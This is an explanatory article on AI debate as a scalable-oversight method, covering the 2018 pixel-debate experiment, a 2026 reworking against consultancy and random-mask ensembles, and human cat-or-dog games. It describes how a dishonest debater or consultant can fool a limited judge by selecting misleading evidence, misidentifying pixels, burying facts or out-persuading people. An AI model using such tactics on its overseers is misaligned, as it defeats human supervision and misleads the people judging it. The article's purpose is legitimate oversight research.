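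The MNIST experiments used only two digits at a time, 2 and 4 or 6 and 9. The measured precision stayed above the guaranteed minimum, which was calculated assuming that k is not large. The guaranteed minimum was close to the measured precision for large masks but much weaker for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits. The six-pixel debate is closer to the small-mask case.

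They also compared different ways for the players to choose pixels. In some runs both players searched for good pixels on each test image, and in others both were networks that had learned from training images. In a third set, Merlin was a network but Morgana searched directly, which put Merlin at a disadvantage. Both players in the 2018 experiment had the same access to the judge, so its results don't cover a debate where the liar has better access than the honest player.

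Wäldchen and colleagues also argued that ordinary debate can't offer the same guarantee, because the judge sees both players' evidence together. In a simplified version of their counterexample, an "image" is a pair of numbers. The pair (3, 4) belongs to one class, while (3, 2) and (5, 4) belong to the other, so neither number in (3, 4) determines its class alone. The honest player always reveals the smaller number, and the judge assumes the largest pair that fits. For (3, 4), the honest player reveals the 3, and the judge correctly picks (3, 4) over (3, 2). The liar can only repeat the 3 or reveal the 4, which confirms the answer.

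The judge is always right in this example, so it is an objection to using the revealed evidence as an explanation, and debate could still produce correct answers. The code also works only if the judge has learned how the honest player chooses what to reveal, which the 2018 judge had no chance to do.

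## Was it the opponent that raised accuracy, or the choice of evidence?

The 2018 comparison with random pixels couldn't separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of choosing the evidence. A 2026 forum post, with public code and saved results, reworked the experiment to separate them by adding an agent that chooses evidence without an opponent. When the judge had learned only from random masks, most of the improvement on MNIST appeared without an opponent, although the opponent made the agent's answers more reliable on every set of images. When the judge had learned from the game itself, the opponent made no clear difference.

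### Consultancy as a baseline

The usual way to remove the opponent is consultancy, in which a single AI tries to convince a judge that asks questions (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*).

How hard this baseline is to beat depends on who picks the answer. According to *Open consultancy*, debate papers usually have the consultant argue for an answer drawn at random. With two possible answers, the consultant defends the false one half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. *Open consultancy* proposes letting the consultant choose its answer, provided it is trained to be as convincing as possible. It will then tell the truth whenever the truth is the easiest answer to argue for.

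The 2026 study used the open version. Its consultant considers every label and every set of cells it could reveal, then picks the combination that gets the highest probability from the judge. The judge asks no questions. This consultant is a harder baseline for debate to beat than one given a random answer.

### What changed from 2018

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | four or six pixels | four of 36 square cells |
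| Blank areas | players can't reveal them | players can reveal them |
| Who defends the truth | the honest player, by assignment | the agent, if it chooses to |
| Opponent's task | make a false label win | lower the judge's probability for the agent's label (in the main version) |
| Search | 10,000 rollouts per move | every possible ending, or a sample of them when the judge is learning |
| Judge | frozen | frozen or trained |
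| Baselines | random pixels | random cells, a random-mask ensemble and consultancy |
| Images | MNIST | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 |

Revealing blank areas helps the honest player less than one might expect, because the frozen judge probably can't tell a blank pixel from a hidden one.

In a two-turn debate, the agent names a label and reveals two cells, and the opponent then reveals two more. In a four-turn debate, they take turns revealing one cell at a time. The agent names the label that would do best under perfect play, whether or not it is true.

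The author's main measure is selection accuracy, the share of images for which the agent's label is correct, because a user would receive that label as the answer. Judge accuracy is the share for which the judge's own top label is correct, given the final mask.

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Each of the three collections also has a whitened version, meant to remove the simplest clues to an image's class. For each class, the author shifted and rescaled the images so that every pixel has the same average and spread, and no two pixels tend to rise and fall together. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values, can do no better than guessing on these images, so the judge has to rely on more complicated patterns.

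A network given whole images classified whitened ones more accurately than ordinary ones, scoring 99.7% against 99.2% on digits and 97.0% against 90.5% on clothes. This is probably because each class goes through its own transformation, which leaves traces that a network can learn. The whitened sets are therefore useful for testing how easily an agent can exploit a judge, but they don't resemble pictures that anyone would need help to classify.

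### Results with a frozen judge

The frozen judge learned from masks of four random cells. The table gives its accuracy on one such mask, followed by selection accuracy under each method. Both players search perfectly:

| Images | One random mask | Random-mask ensemble | Consultancy | Debate, two turns | Debate, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
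| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% |

On ordinary MNIST, accuracy was about 30 points higher with consultancy than with a single random mask, and about 5 points higher again with debate. If debate had been compared only with random cells, as in 2018, all 35 points would have seemed to come from debate. The proportions may be different for the 2018 game, which had other rules and was evaluated by how often an assigned honest player won.

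The random-mask ensemble beat consultancy on all six sets without choosing any evidence. For each image, it averages the judge's probabilities over all 58,905 possible masks and picks the label with the highest average. If the judge ranks the correct digit first on 60% of masks and spreads its mistakes over several other digits, the correct digit will usually have the highest average. Averaging therefore raises the judge's accuracy from 60.6% on one mask to 93.5%. Averaging over fewer masks can work nearly as well. With another judge on whitened clothes, accuracy was 64.4% with 256 random masks and 64.6% with all 58,905.

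An ensemble is not subject to the judge's usual limit, since its masks together cover the whole image. It is like giving a few hundred people one random page each from a long document and counting their votes. The ensemble still shows how much information the judge's ordinary opinions already contain. Debate improved on it by less than 2 points on MNIST and did worse on three of the six sets.

The opponent raised selection accuracy most on the whitened digits and clothes, by more than 20 points. On whitened digits, consultancy accuracy fell to 72.0%, so on 28% of images the most convincing mask supported a false digit. With an opponent, the agent's label was correct about 93% of the time. The ensemble reached 94.7% with the same judge, so the judge was accurate on average, and the consultant was finding the masks that the judge misclassified.

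The frozen judge could have recognised nearly every digit from well-chosen cells. In one test, a helpful agent took the label predicted by a whole-image classifier and revealed the four cells that made the judge most confident in it. The judge was right on 99.2% of ordinary digits and 99.7% of whitened ones, the same accuracy as the classifier. Consultancy's losses therefore come from letting the agent claim whichever label it can defend best, since sometimes another set of cells makes a stronger case for a false label.

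Debate looks less favourable when measured by judge accuracy. On ordinary MNIST, the judge's top label was correct for 90.4% of images under consultancy, 88.8% in two-turn debates and 89.9% in four-turn debates. Debate did better than consultancy on the other five sets, by as much as 14 points on whitened clothes. The judge gets less evidence for the true label in a debate because the opponent picks half the cells to undermine the agent's label, which is usually true.

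### Agents that search less hard

If consultancy fails because the agent finds exceptional masks, an agent that searches less thoroughly should give better answers. The author tested this with quantilizers, which researchers proposed in 2016 as a way to limit how hard a system optimises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted way of choosing actions, here a random draw. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. It acts entirely at random when q is 1 and comes closer to always taking the best action as q approaches 0.

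No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the random draw, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of a random draw

Suppose six of the 58,905 masks of an image would fool the judge. A consultant that always picks the most convincing mask may pick one of those six every time. A consultant that picks at random from the most convincing 1%, or 589 masks, will pick one of the six at most about 1% of the time.

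The consultant also has to choose a label, and it picks the one that gets the highest average probability over its best k masks. The author did not randomise this choice, since a random label would be wrong nine times out of ten. With k at 1, the consultant searches at full strength. With k at 58,905, it averages over every mask, so it picks the same label as the random-mask ensemble. The result can depend on k, as these invented probabilities for a handwritten 5 show:

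| Label | Best mask | Average of the best 100 masks | Average of all masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (true) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 8 (false) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

A full-strength consultant claims the 8 because of one unusual mask. The two weaker versions claim the 5.

An opponent can prevent the same mistake without weakening the agent. The mask that gives the 8 a probability of 0.99 requires revealing four particular cells, and in a debate the agent reveals only two of them. If the opponent's best reply would lower the 8's probability to 0.15 but the 5's only to 0.60, the agent will claim the 5.

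The measured curves fit this account. As the consultant's search became stronger, its selection accuracy fell on all six sets, by 3.1 points on ordinary MNIST and 22.8 points on whitened MNIST. It was never more than 0.17 points above the ensemble's. Debate's accuracy stayed close to the ensemble's throughout, and at full strength it was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above.

Comparing the protocols at full strength favours debate, because consultancy is at or near its worst at that strength. So the author also compared each protocol at its best strength, with equally strong players in the debates. In that comparison, debate scored 1.9 points higher than the ensemble on MNIST, 2.9 higher on whitened clothes, and less than 1 higher on the other four sets. Even these small gains may be slightly too high, because the author used the test images to pick the best strengths.

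On five of the six sets, judge accuracy first rose as the consultant got better at finding clear evidence, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge. On the sixth, ordinary MNIST, it kept rising up to full strength. At the best strength for each protocol, the judge was more accurate under consultancy on four sets, and debate led on the other two by at most 1.2 points.

Another experiment varied the two debaters' strengths separately. A stronger opponent made the agent's label slightly more likely to be true on nearly every set, but it also made the final mask harder for the judge to classify, whereas a stronger agent made the mask easier to classify. An opponent can therefore improve the answer even when it makes the revealed pixels more confusing, because the agent anticipates the opponent's criticism when it chooses its label.

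### Judges that learn from the game

Fooling a frozen judge takes advantage of its assumption that the cells are a random sample. Debate theory assumes a judge who is limited only in how much it can compute, and who knows that opposing players chose the evidence. To get closer to this, the author trained new judges on the masks the players actually choose:

1. The players search for their best moves against the current judge.
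2. The judge classifies the image from the cells they reveal.
3. The training program adjusts the judge slightly towards the true label.
4. The players search again, now against the adjusted judge.

The players follow a fixed search procedure, so only the judge learns. Unstable training was not a problem. The search never uses the true label, so the players can't develop a private code for it, as a teacher and a student who learn together could.

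Searching every ending after each adjustment would have taken too long, so each protocol used 1,296 runs of the judge per image. The consultant tried 1,296 random masks. In two-turn debates, the agent considered 36 pairs of cells and the opponent considered 36 replies to each. In four-turn debates, each player considered six cells at every turn.

The author also tested three rules for the opponent. It could name no label, name one right after the agent did, or wait until all four cells were visible. Some judges saw the labels the players had named, and others saw only the cells. These are the results for MNIST:

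| Protocol | Judge accuracy, labels hidden | Selection accuracy, labels hidden | Selection accuracy, labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| Two turns, opponent names no label | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Two turns, opponent names a label early | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Two turns, opponent names a label last | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Four turns, opponent names no label | 85.2% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
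| Four turns, opponent names a label early | 58.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Four turns, opponent names a label last | 81.4% | 84.6% | 88.8% |

No form of debate beat consultancy on MNIST. On whitened clothes with visible labels, one two-turn version reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for consultancy. The author trained only one judge for each setting, and the choice of 10,000 test images alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

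Training the judge also changes how chosen evidence compares with random evidence. On whitened clothes, a full-strength consultant facing the frozen judge did worse than a single random mask. With a trained judge, the consultant reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the frozen judge's ensemble. Chosen evidence can therefore be more useful than the average of all random evidence if the judge has learned how the agent chooses it.

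When the judge saw the labels, its accuracy matched selection accuracy almost exactly, because it had learned to accept the agent's label in nearly every case. But accepting a false label increased the judge's error during training, so it also learned to give lower probabilities to labels that the cells didn't support. If it had ignored the cells, the agent could have claimed anything. Instead, the agent had to pick a label that the judge would still accept after seeing the cells.

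The consultancy judge was slightly more accurate when the labels were hidden (95.8%) than when it saw them (94.4%). But the judges that saw the labels also used a smaller image-processing network, so the difference may come from the network rather than the labels.

Four-turn debates did much worse than two-turn ones. The author found no clear explanation, but the limited search is a plausible cause. At its first turn, the agent chose from about six of the 36 cells, which may not have included a good one. When the players could search every ending against the frozen judge, the number of turns changed selection accuracy by less than half a percentage point on every set. A smaller search also hurt consultancy in another run on whitened clothes, where cutting the consultant's search from 1,296 masks to 324 lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 73.6%.

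### Does it help to know who revealed what?

In the debates, the trained judges could tell which player had revealed each cell. To test whether this helped, the author trained a control for each debate judge under the same rules but with the cells shuffled, so the control couldn't tell who had chosen them.

When the judge couldn't see the agent's label and the opponent named none, knowing which player had revealed each cell raised the judge's accuracy from 87.0% to 92.3% in two-turn debates and from 73.7% to 85.2% in four-turn ones. This suggests that the judge learned to read the two players' cells differently. But the author pointed out that the judge could instead be using the agent's cells to guess the agent's label, which is usually right.

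Most of the advantage disappeared once the judge could see the label, which supports the second explanation. On MNIST, the debate judges then scored between 0.7 points below and 1.2 points above their controls.

Selection accuracy shows little evidence that the source of the cells matters, even when the labels are hidden. In four of the six comparisons on MNIST, the agent's label was true more often with the shuffled control than with the debate judge. The largest gap was 92.1% versus 88.1%, in two-turn debates where the opponent named its label last. Knowing who revealed each cell helped the judge interpret the final mask, but it didn't consistently make the agent more likely to choose the true label.

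### When both debaters name the same label

The table has one strange result. When the opponent named its label early and the judge couldn't see the labels, judge accuracy fell to about 58%, slightly below the frozen judge's accuracy on random cells, while the agent's own label was still true about 90% of the time. The cause is the scoring rule:

agent's score = judge's probability for the agent's label − judge's probability for the opponent's label

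If the agent names a strong label, any other label will probably lose to it, so the opponent does best by naming the same one. The two probabilities are then equal and the score is zero whatever the players reveal. Neither player has any reason to choose useful cells, and the judge in effect receives random ones.

The 2018 game avoided this by assigning the players different labels. The author argued against copying that rule in real debates because there is no reliable way to check whether two free-form answers really differ. Letting the opponent attack an answer without giving its own also avoids the problem, but the author worried that this would make criticism too easy and leave the judge with too little confidence in good answers.

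The author's solution was to let the opponent name its label after all four cells are visible. The opponent will then name whichever label the judge ranks highest, so the score becomes

agent's score = judge's probability for the agent's label − judge's highest probability for any label

This value is never positive, and it is zero only if the agent's label ranks first. The agent therefore has to reveal cells that make its label rank first, while the opponent looks for cells that make another label rank higher. With this rule, the judge recovered most of its accuracy, reaching 87.8% in two-turn debates, but its accuracy was higher, at 92.3%, when the opponent named no label.

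The author also trained some judges to estimate only whether the agent's label was correct, instead of choosing among all ten labels. With this design, selection accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, for ten of the 13 judges and reached at most 20.4% for the rest, even as the judges' measured error kept falling. The judges probably learned to call every label wrong. The agent would then have had no reason to prefer the true label, and a label chosen without regard to the truth is wrong 90% of the time, so the judges would usually have been right.

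### What the opponent contributed

The author concluded that the opponent acted mostly as a regulariser, which in machine learning is something that stops a system from exploiting accidental features of whatever it optimises. With a frozen judge, those features are the rare masks that make a false label look certain. An agent that controls only half of the mask can't reliably produce one. Once the judge had learned from the game, it was harder to exploit, and the advantage of having an opponent disappeared.

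According to the PSPACE argument, an opponent also lets a judge check claims it couldn't check from a single agent's evidence. In the two-turn game, the judge could in principle test whether there are two cells that lead it to accept a label whatever two cells the opponent adds. If true labels passed this test more reliably than they passed an inspection of four supporting cells, a trained judge should have done better in debate than in consultancy, but the author found no sign that it did.

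A regulariser can still be useful. At full strength, the opponent raised selection accuracy with the frozen judge by between 4.8 and 22.9 points, depending on the images. The frozen judge is the more realistic one if people who supervise a capable AI system can't weaken it or train themselves out of their own errors, which may be the case. The ensemble would take fewer resources to protect against those errors, but it works only if random evidence tends to point to the truth.

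Averaging judgments based on random pixels usually gives the right answer for images of digits and clothes, as the ensemble's accuracy shows. The author doubted that this would hold for most questions that need supervision. A few random lines from a book will rarely answer a specific question about it, and averaging the opinions of many readers who each saw different lines could favour a wrong answer. None of the six image sets tests this directly. CIFAR-10 comes closest, since the ensemble was right on fewer than half of its images. Full-strength debate did slightly worse than the ensemble there, so weak random evidence doesn't automatically make an opponent more useful.

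The trained-judge results are weaker evidence against debate than they may appear, partly because the agent had only two cells to make its case, while a consultant had four. The author thought it fair to give every protocol the same amount of evidence, but also suggested a version where the agent reveals three cells and the opponent one. One cell might be enough to spoil a misleading mask, and the agent would have more room for useful evidence. Because the opponent chose the other two cells, the agent in a two-turn debate also had only 36 pairs to choose from, while the consultant chose the best of 1,296 complete masks. When the author cut the consultant's search on CIFAR-10 to 144 masks, to match the debates in that run, debate scored slightly higher, at 46.0% against 44.9%. The author estimated that this difference was not statistically significant.

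The judges were small networks, and the author did not rule out that larger ones would make better use of an opponent. The players also could not explain their evidence. In one test, they could attach a one-bit signal to each cell, which the judge could learn to interpret. The players mainly used the signals to repeat the agent's label, which the judge already knew, and judge accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.3 points. Arguments in words can do part of the judge's reasoning for it, but four bits can hardly do that.

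Training the judge also required the true label after every game, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid by fixing their judge in advance. The author used the trained judge to represent someone who understands how the players choose evidence, and did not propose the training as a practical method. People could gain some of that understanding by practising on questions with known answers. Results on the test images show that the skill carries over to new digits from the same collection, but that is a much easier step than going from questions people can check to ones they can't.

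Experiments with language models give stronger support to the idea that the opponent raises accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text they couldn't read, and both human and machine judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that, on a similar reading task, training models to win debates made language-model judges more accurate, while training consultants to persuade the judge did not. In the pixel game with a frozen judge, making the consultant stronger also eventually stopped helping, but debates didn't improve steadily with stronger players either.

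Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability. The networks in the pixel game may be below a similar threshold, although they are hard to call weak at their own task. The trained consultancy judge identified 95.8% of digits from four cells, which leaves an opponent little room to raise accuracy on MNIST.

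## What does the pixel game leave out?

Players in the pixel game reveal evidence but can't discuss it. They can't describe a shape, answer a question or accuse each other of lying, and the judge alone decides what the pixels mean. As a next step, Irving and colleagues proposed a game between people that adds conversation. In that game, a tiny amount of evidence that nobody can fake can support a much longer argument, but only for some kinds of claim.

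### The cat-or-dog game

Two debaters see a photograph of either a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. One debater argues that it shows a cat, and the other that it shows a dog. They can say anything, true or false, and draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater can also reveal one pixel during the whole debate, and the judge always sees its true colour. Irving and colleagues built a website for the game. They advised assigning the sides at random, because debaters who choose their own might both decide to be honest. They also suggested a version about a Wikipedia page, with one word to reveal instead of one pixel.

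In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says the photograph shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice draws a thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument continues until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob has no plausible story left. Alice then reveals the pixel and wins.

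A debater can refute any false claim about a colour by revealing one pixel. Suppose Alice states the colours of 200 pixels and misreports one. A judge who checked one of them at random would catch the lie 0.5% of the time, but Bob can see the photograph, so he can reveal the pixel that Alice misreported. If he doesn't, he has in effect conceded all 200 claims, and the judge can rely on them without seeing any of the pixels. If Bob disputes a true claim, Alice can reveal that pixel herself.

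This works only if the judge treats one proven falsehood as decisive and Bob keeps his pixel in reserve. If he uses it as ordinary evidence, Alice can misreport colours for the rest of the debate and he can no longer prove it.

The evidence that honesty wins this game is informal. Irving and colleagues wrote that lying was extremely difficult once people knew how to play, and that the honest debater usually won, but they gave no win rate and left formal experiments for later. They also wrote in the post that people find it hard to make up a detailed lie, so to be fair to the liar, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information.

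One person who played the game several times noticed the same difficulty. An honest debater can immediately point out the eyes, nose and paws, while a liar has to consider whether each invented detail will expose the lie later. The player suggested giving the liar a tool that finds a similar photograph of the other animal, so that the liar could describe one consistent picture. A capable AI system might not need the tool, so games between people may overstate how hard it is to lie.

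### What one pixel can't settle

The same player found single pixels much less useful than expected. They worked reliably for only one feature, the shape of the pupil. If one debater draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the other draws a square one, some pixels fall inside only one box, and revealing one of those pixels shows who is right.

Whiskers are strong evidence for a cat, but no single pixel can prove they are there. A light pixel could belong to a whisker, to white fur or to a reflection on dark fur. The honest debater could claim that a whole line of pixels is light, and the opponent could refute this by revealing a dark one. But the website offers only rectangles, so describing a curved whisker takes many of them, or a long list of pixels that the judge must assemble into a picture. The liar can then accept every colour on the list and say the line is a reflection.

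Facts about the world outside the photograph are harder still. In one game, the honest player argued that the animal was a cat because dogs never have tortoiseshell colouring. A judge who knew little about animals would have had to take that on trust, and a liar could invent a similar rule about breeds that the pixels couldn't disprove. In another game, both debaters described a colouring found only in dogs. The one arguing for a cat didn't object, apparently because they didn't know this, so their silence wasn't a concession.

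A liar can also tell many small lies. If it calls a light grey pixel medium grey, the honest debater can reveal the pixel, but a judge who sees one grey dot without its surroundings may not consider the description false. The honest debater has then used its only pixel, and the liar can call a white pixel black. In one real game, a debater revealed a pixel that it said was part of a pupil. Its brightness was 64 on a scale from 0 to 255. The opponent revealed a neighbouring pixel with a brightness of 8, dark enough to be the real pupil. The first debater had shown the pixel's true colour but misidentified what the pixel was part of.

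People who discussed these games replied that debaters should quote exact colour values. AI systems don't need impressions such as "medium grey", so the judge could rule against any debater that used them. An opponent could then prove a lie about brightness even if it was off by a single level. An honest debater could also list many exact values, which might make the truth more convincing even without exposing a lie. The player objected that long lists use up the judge's time. At the extreme, each debater could describe the whole photograph and the honest one would be sure to win, but a photograph of 500 by 500 pixels has 250,000 colour values, and debate is meant for cases where the judge can't take in that much.

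Exact values also don't help when the debaters agree about every pixel but disagree about what the pixels show. If the image shows a dark-coated cat, a liar could point to a spot on the chest, call it the nose and describe a Labrador. The honest debater would say the spot is chest fur. The pixel would be dark in either case, so revealing it doesn't settle the dispute. The honest debater might do better by arguing about the pupils, but the liar could meanwhile make five arguments for a dog, each of which takes time to answer.

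The digit game avoids disputes over what the evidence means because the judge does all the interpreting. The classifier has learned where each digit tends to have ink, and the players can't contest what it has learned. In a real debate, the agents may disagree mainly about interpretation. Suppose one agent argues that a drug prolongs life by clearing out aged cells, and another argues that it shortens life because the dying cells cause damage. They may accept all the same measurements, so the judge needs to know enough biology to weigh the two inferences. An honest agent could try to teach the judge, perhaps by citing a textbook, but there may be no textbook on the question. In 2018 it was an open question whether honest agents keep their advantage when claims are hard to check, and the digit game can't settle it because all the evidence in the game consists of true pixel values.

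### A judge that lacks only information

The pixel judge's handicap is also unusually easy to fix. A similar classifier that sees whole images recognises about 99% of digits, so the judge's main problem is missing information, and a few good pixels can supply it. A person supervising a more capable system might have all the information and still be unable to understand it.

Irving and colleagues gave the example of a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one small inference, perhaps from three agreed statements about "functors" and "adjoints" to a fourth. The judge may not know what the words mean but can still check whether the fourth statement follows from the other three. Alice can't keep rejecting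 one statement after another, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Precommitment limits the liar in the pixel game in the same way.

Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. People may be bad at checking logic that contains unfamiliar words, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks valid. In a long debate, a judge might also understand any three consecutive statements out of a hundred but be unable to follow the whole. In theory such a judge is still good enough, but they thought people might make more mistakes when judging this way. The pixel judge has neither problem, because it receives all six pixels at once and never has to follow an argument.

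Later experiments suggest that it matters whether the judge lacks information or ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that many of them resemble the pixel game because they hide a text from the judge. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues also included tasks in which the judge had the same material as the debaters but was a weaker model. On those tasks, judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which they hear from a single adviser, but only about as accurate as when they answered without help.

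### A judge without prejudices

The classifier makes mistakes, but it has no stake in the answer. People tend to accept a weak argument when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues listed possible remedies: taking a majority vote among judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training people with practice debates, or instructing them to answer from knowledge rather than belief. Even if all of these failed, it might be useful to know which questions people can't judge reliably. They also proposed an experiment to measure how bias changes as a debate grows from one step to two or three, using a subject on which people are biased when they answer alone.

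*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggested that debate may amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who changes their mind when someone points out the bias could reach better answers than they would alone. But a judge who welcomes any support for what they already believe would reward debaters for supplying it, and the best strategy could then be a convincing falsehood. The paper offered the intuition that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. It called for experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge, so that researchers could study human judgement without waiting for better language models.

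The pixel game can show how players exploit a judge's mistakes, but those mistakes are easier to correct than prejudice. The random-mask ensemble showed that averaging over many masks cancels out most of the frozen judge's errors, whereas a majority vote won't remove a prejudice that most people share.

Giving the judge more evidence may not remove a bias either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that were given a picture and asked to choose the better of two answers about it. They often favoured the more informative answer even when the picture didn't support it. In one case, the judge had all the evidence but chose an answer because it named a park, even though the same model could detect that nothing in the picture revealed the name.

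It was also an open question in 2018 whether people can judge a debate accurately when both debaters are far better than they are at persuading and deceiving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides evidence that such a gap now exists. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. These results concern how well the systems persuaded people, not whether people ended up closer to the truth.

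Supporters of debate hope that when a judge hears two equally persuasive agents, their skills will cancel out and leave the truth with an advantage. This requires persuasive skill to help true claims at least as much as false ones. In the pixel game without precommitment, better play did help the honest player more than the liar, but the only skill involved was finding pixels. A debater who uses words can also win over the judge with a confident tone or a mass of detail.

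Limits on length may help. The AI systems' advantage came largely from producing a lot of information quickly, and coached human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message lengths. The pixel game has a very strict limit, since each player gets the same few reveals. Irving and colleagues also wanted short statements in real debates, partly because they thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a person into doing something dangerous. If manipulation takes many sentences, the opponent has time to point it out.

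### Players that search instead of learning

The pixel players could test any mask on the actual judge before choosing a move. A debater that uses words can't test its arguments on the person who will judge the debate, so it has to learn in training what convinces people. It will sometimes fail to find the argument that would expose a lie, and the pixel game provides almost no information about how often this would happen.

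Irving and colleagues hoped that agents playing slightly below their best would overlook some arguments but still try to be honest, though they called this "far from a solid argument". Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both agents might learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to expose them. One could then return to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but nobody had a theory guaranteeing that it would.

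The two agents also need to be about equally capable. The usual solution is to use the same network for both, but two copies have the same gaps in their knowledge. If neither copy has learned that a certain colouring is found only in dogs, neither can use that fact to expose a lie. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each agent read the other's activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. An agent could then easily discover its opponent's deliberate lies, but it would still have to convince the judge. This wouldn't help with an unintentional mistake that both copies make.

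Much of the later work with language models also leaves out training. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues instructed existing models to act as debaters and consultants, and acknowledged that a full test would require training them for those roles. Arnesen and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models through self-play.

### Assigned sides and known answers

Because the pixel game assigned the lie to one player, its results don't show how often an agent would tell the truth if it had the choice. The 2026 reworking let the agent pick its own label, and Kenton and colleagues had made a similar change in debates between language models. Judges were slightly more accurate with consultancy than with debate when the AI chose the right answer, but much less accurate with consultancy when it chose the wrong one. Which protocol is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If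 an opponent lowered the judge's accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 20 points when the AI was wrong, debate would be more accurate overall if the AI chose the wrong answer more than about 9% of the time. An experiment that assigns the wrong answer half the time would overstate the opponent's value with an AI that is usually right.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model writes its own answer and a critic chooses whether to agree or disagree with it.

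Assigned sides also affect how a dishonest player behaves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which human consultants often had to defend a wrong answer, and notes that many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A pixel player can obscure evidence only by leaving a pixel hidden, while a speaker can also change the subject or bury an important fact among unimportant ones.

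Every MNIST image has a label, so the researchers always knew which player was right. Real questions may have no agreed answer. In one cat-or-dog game, one debater saw an ambiguous drawing as a cat and the other saw it as a dog. Both thought they had been told to lie, so each argued for the animal they didn't see. If they had argued for the animal they did see, neither would have been lying, and they would still have disagreed. The drawing had large round pupils like a dog's and a pink triangular nose like a cat's, and revealing a pixel of either would not have settled the question. Researchers can't measure how often the honest player wins on such a question, because no label determines which player is honest.

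Irving and colleagues wanted agents to be able to say that they don't know. The judge should reward that answer only if the agent can defend it, since otherwise agents could avoid every hard question. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that, for the traveller, no advantage of Alaska offsets. If agents pleaded ignorance too often, users would notice that debate had stopped being useful. They would find it harder to notice an agent that should have admitted ignorance and didn't, unless its opponent could win by pointing this out.

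Some disagreements may remain even with unlimited time and information. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that an AI system should recognise such cases and choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. The digit judge can do neither because it has to declare a winner.

### Debates between models that can see

Language models that can interpret images have made it possible to replace several parts of the pixel game at once. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, had two such models debate a question about a picture before a judge that couldn't see it. The design compares with the 2018 game as follows:

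| | Pixel game | Adhikari and Lapata |
|---|---|---|
| Players | search programs with access to the judge | vision-language models, prompted to debate |
| Judge | image classifier | language model that can't process images |
| What the judge receives | true pixel values | each debater's arguments and description of the picture |
| Choice of sides | the rules assign the truth to one player | each debater defends the answer it gave on its own |
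| Question | which digit | yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, some at college level |

The debates covered only questions the two models had already answered differently, and each debate lasted two rounds. The judge rated each debater's points for relevance, plausibility and detail, kept those with top marks, and checked them against that debater's own description of the picture. On multiple-choice questions it could reject both answers.

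Four models took part. The table gives each one's accuracy on the questions where it disagreed with another model, followed by the accuracy of the judge's answers after debate and after consultancy:

| Model | Its own answers | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
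| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |

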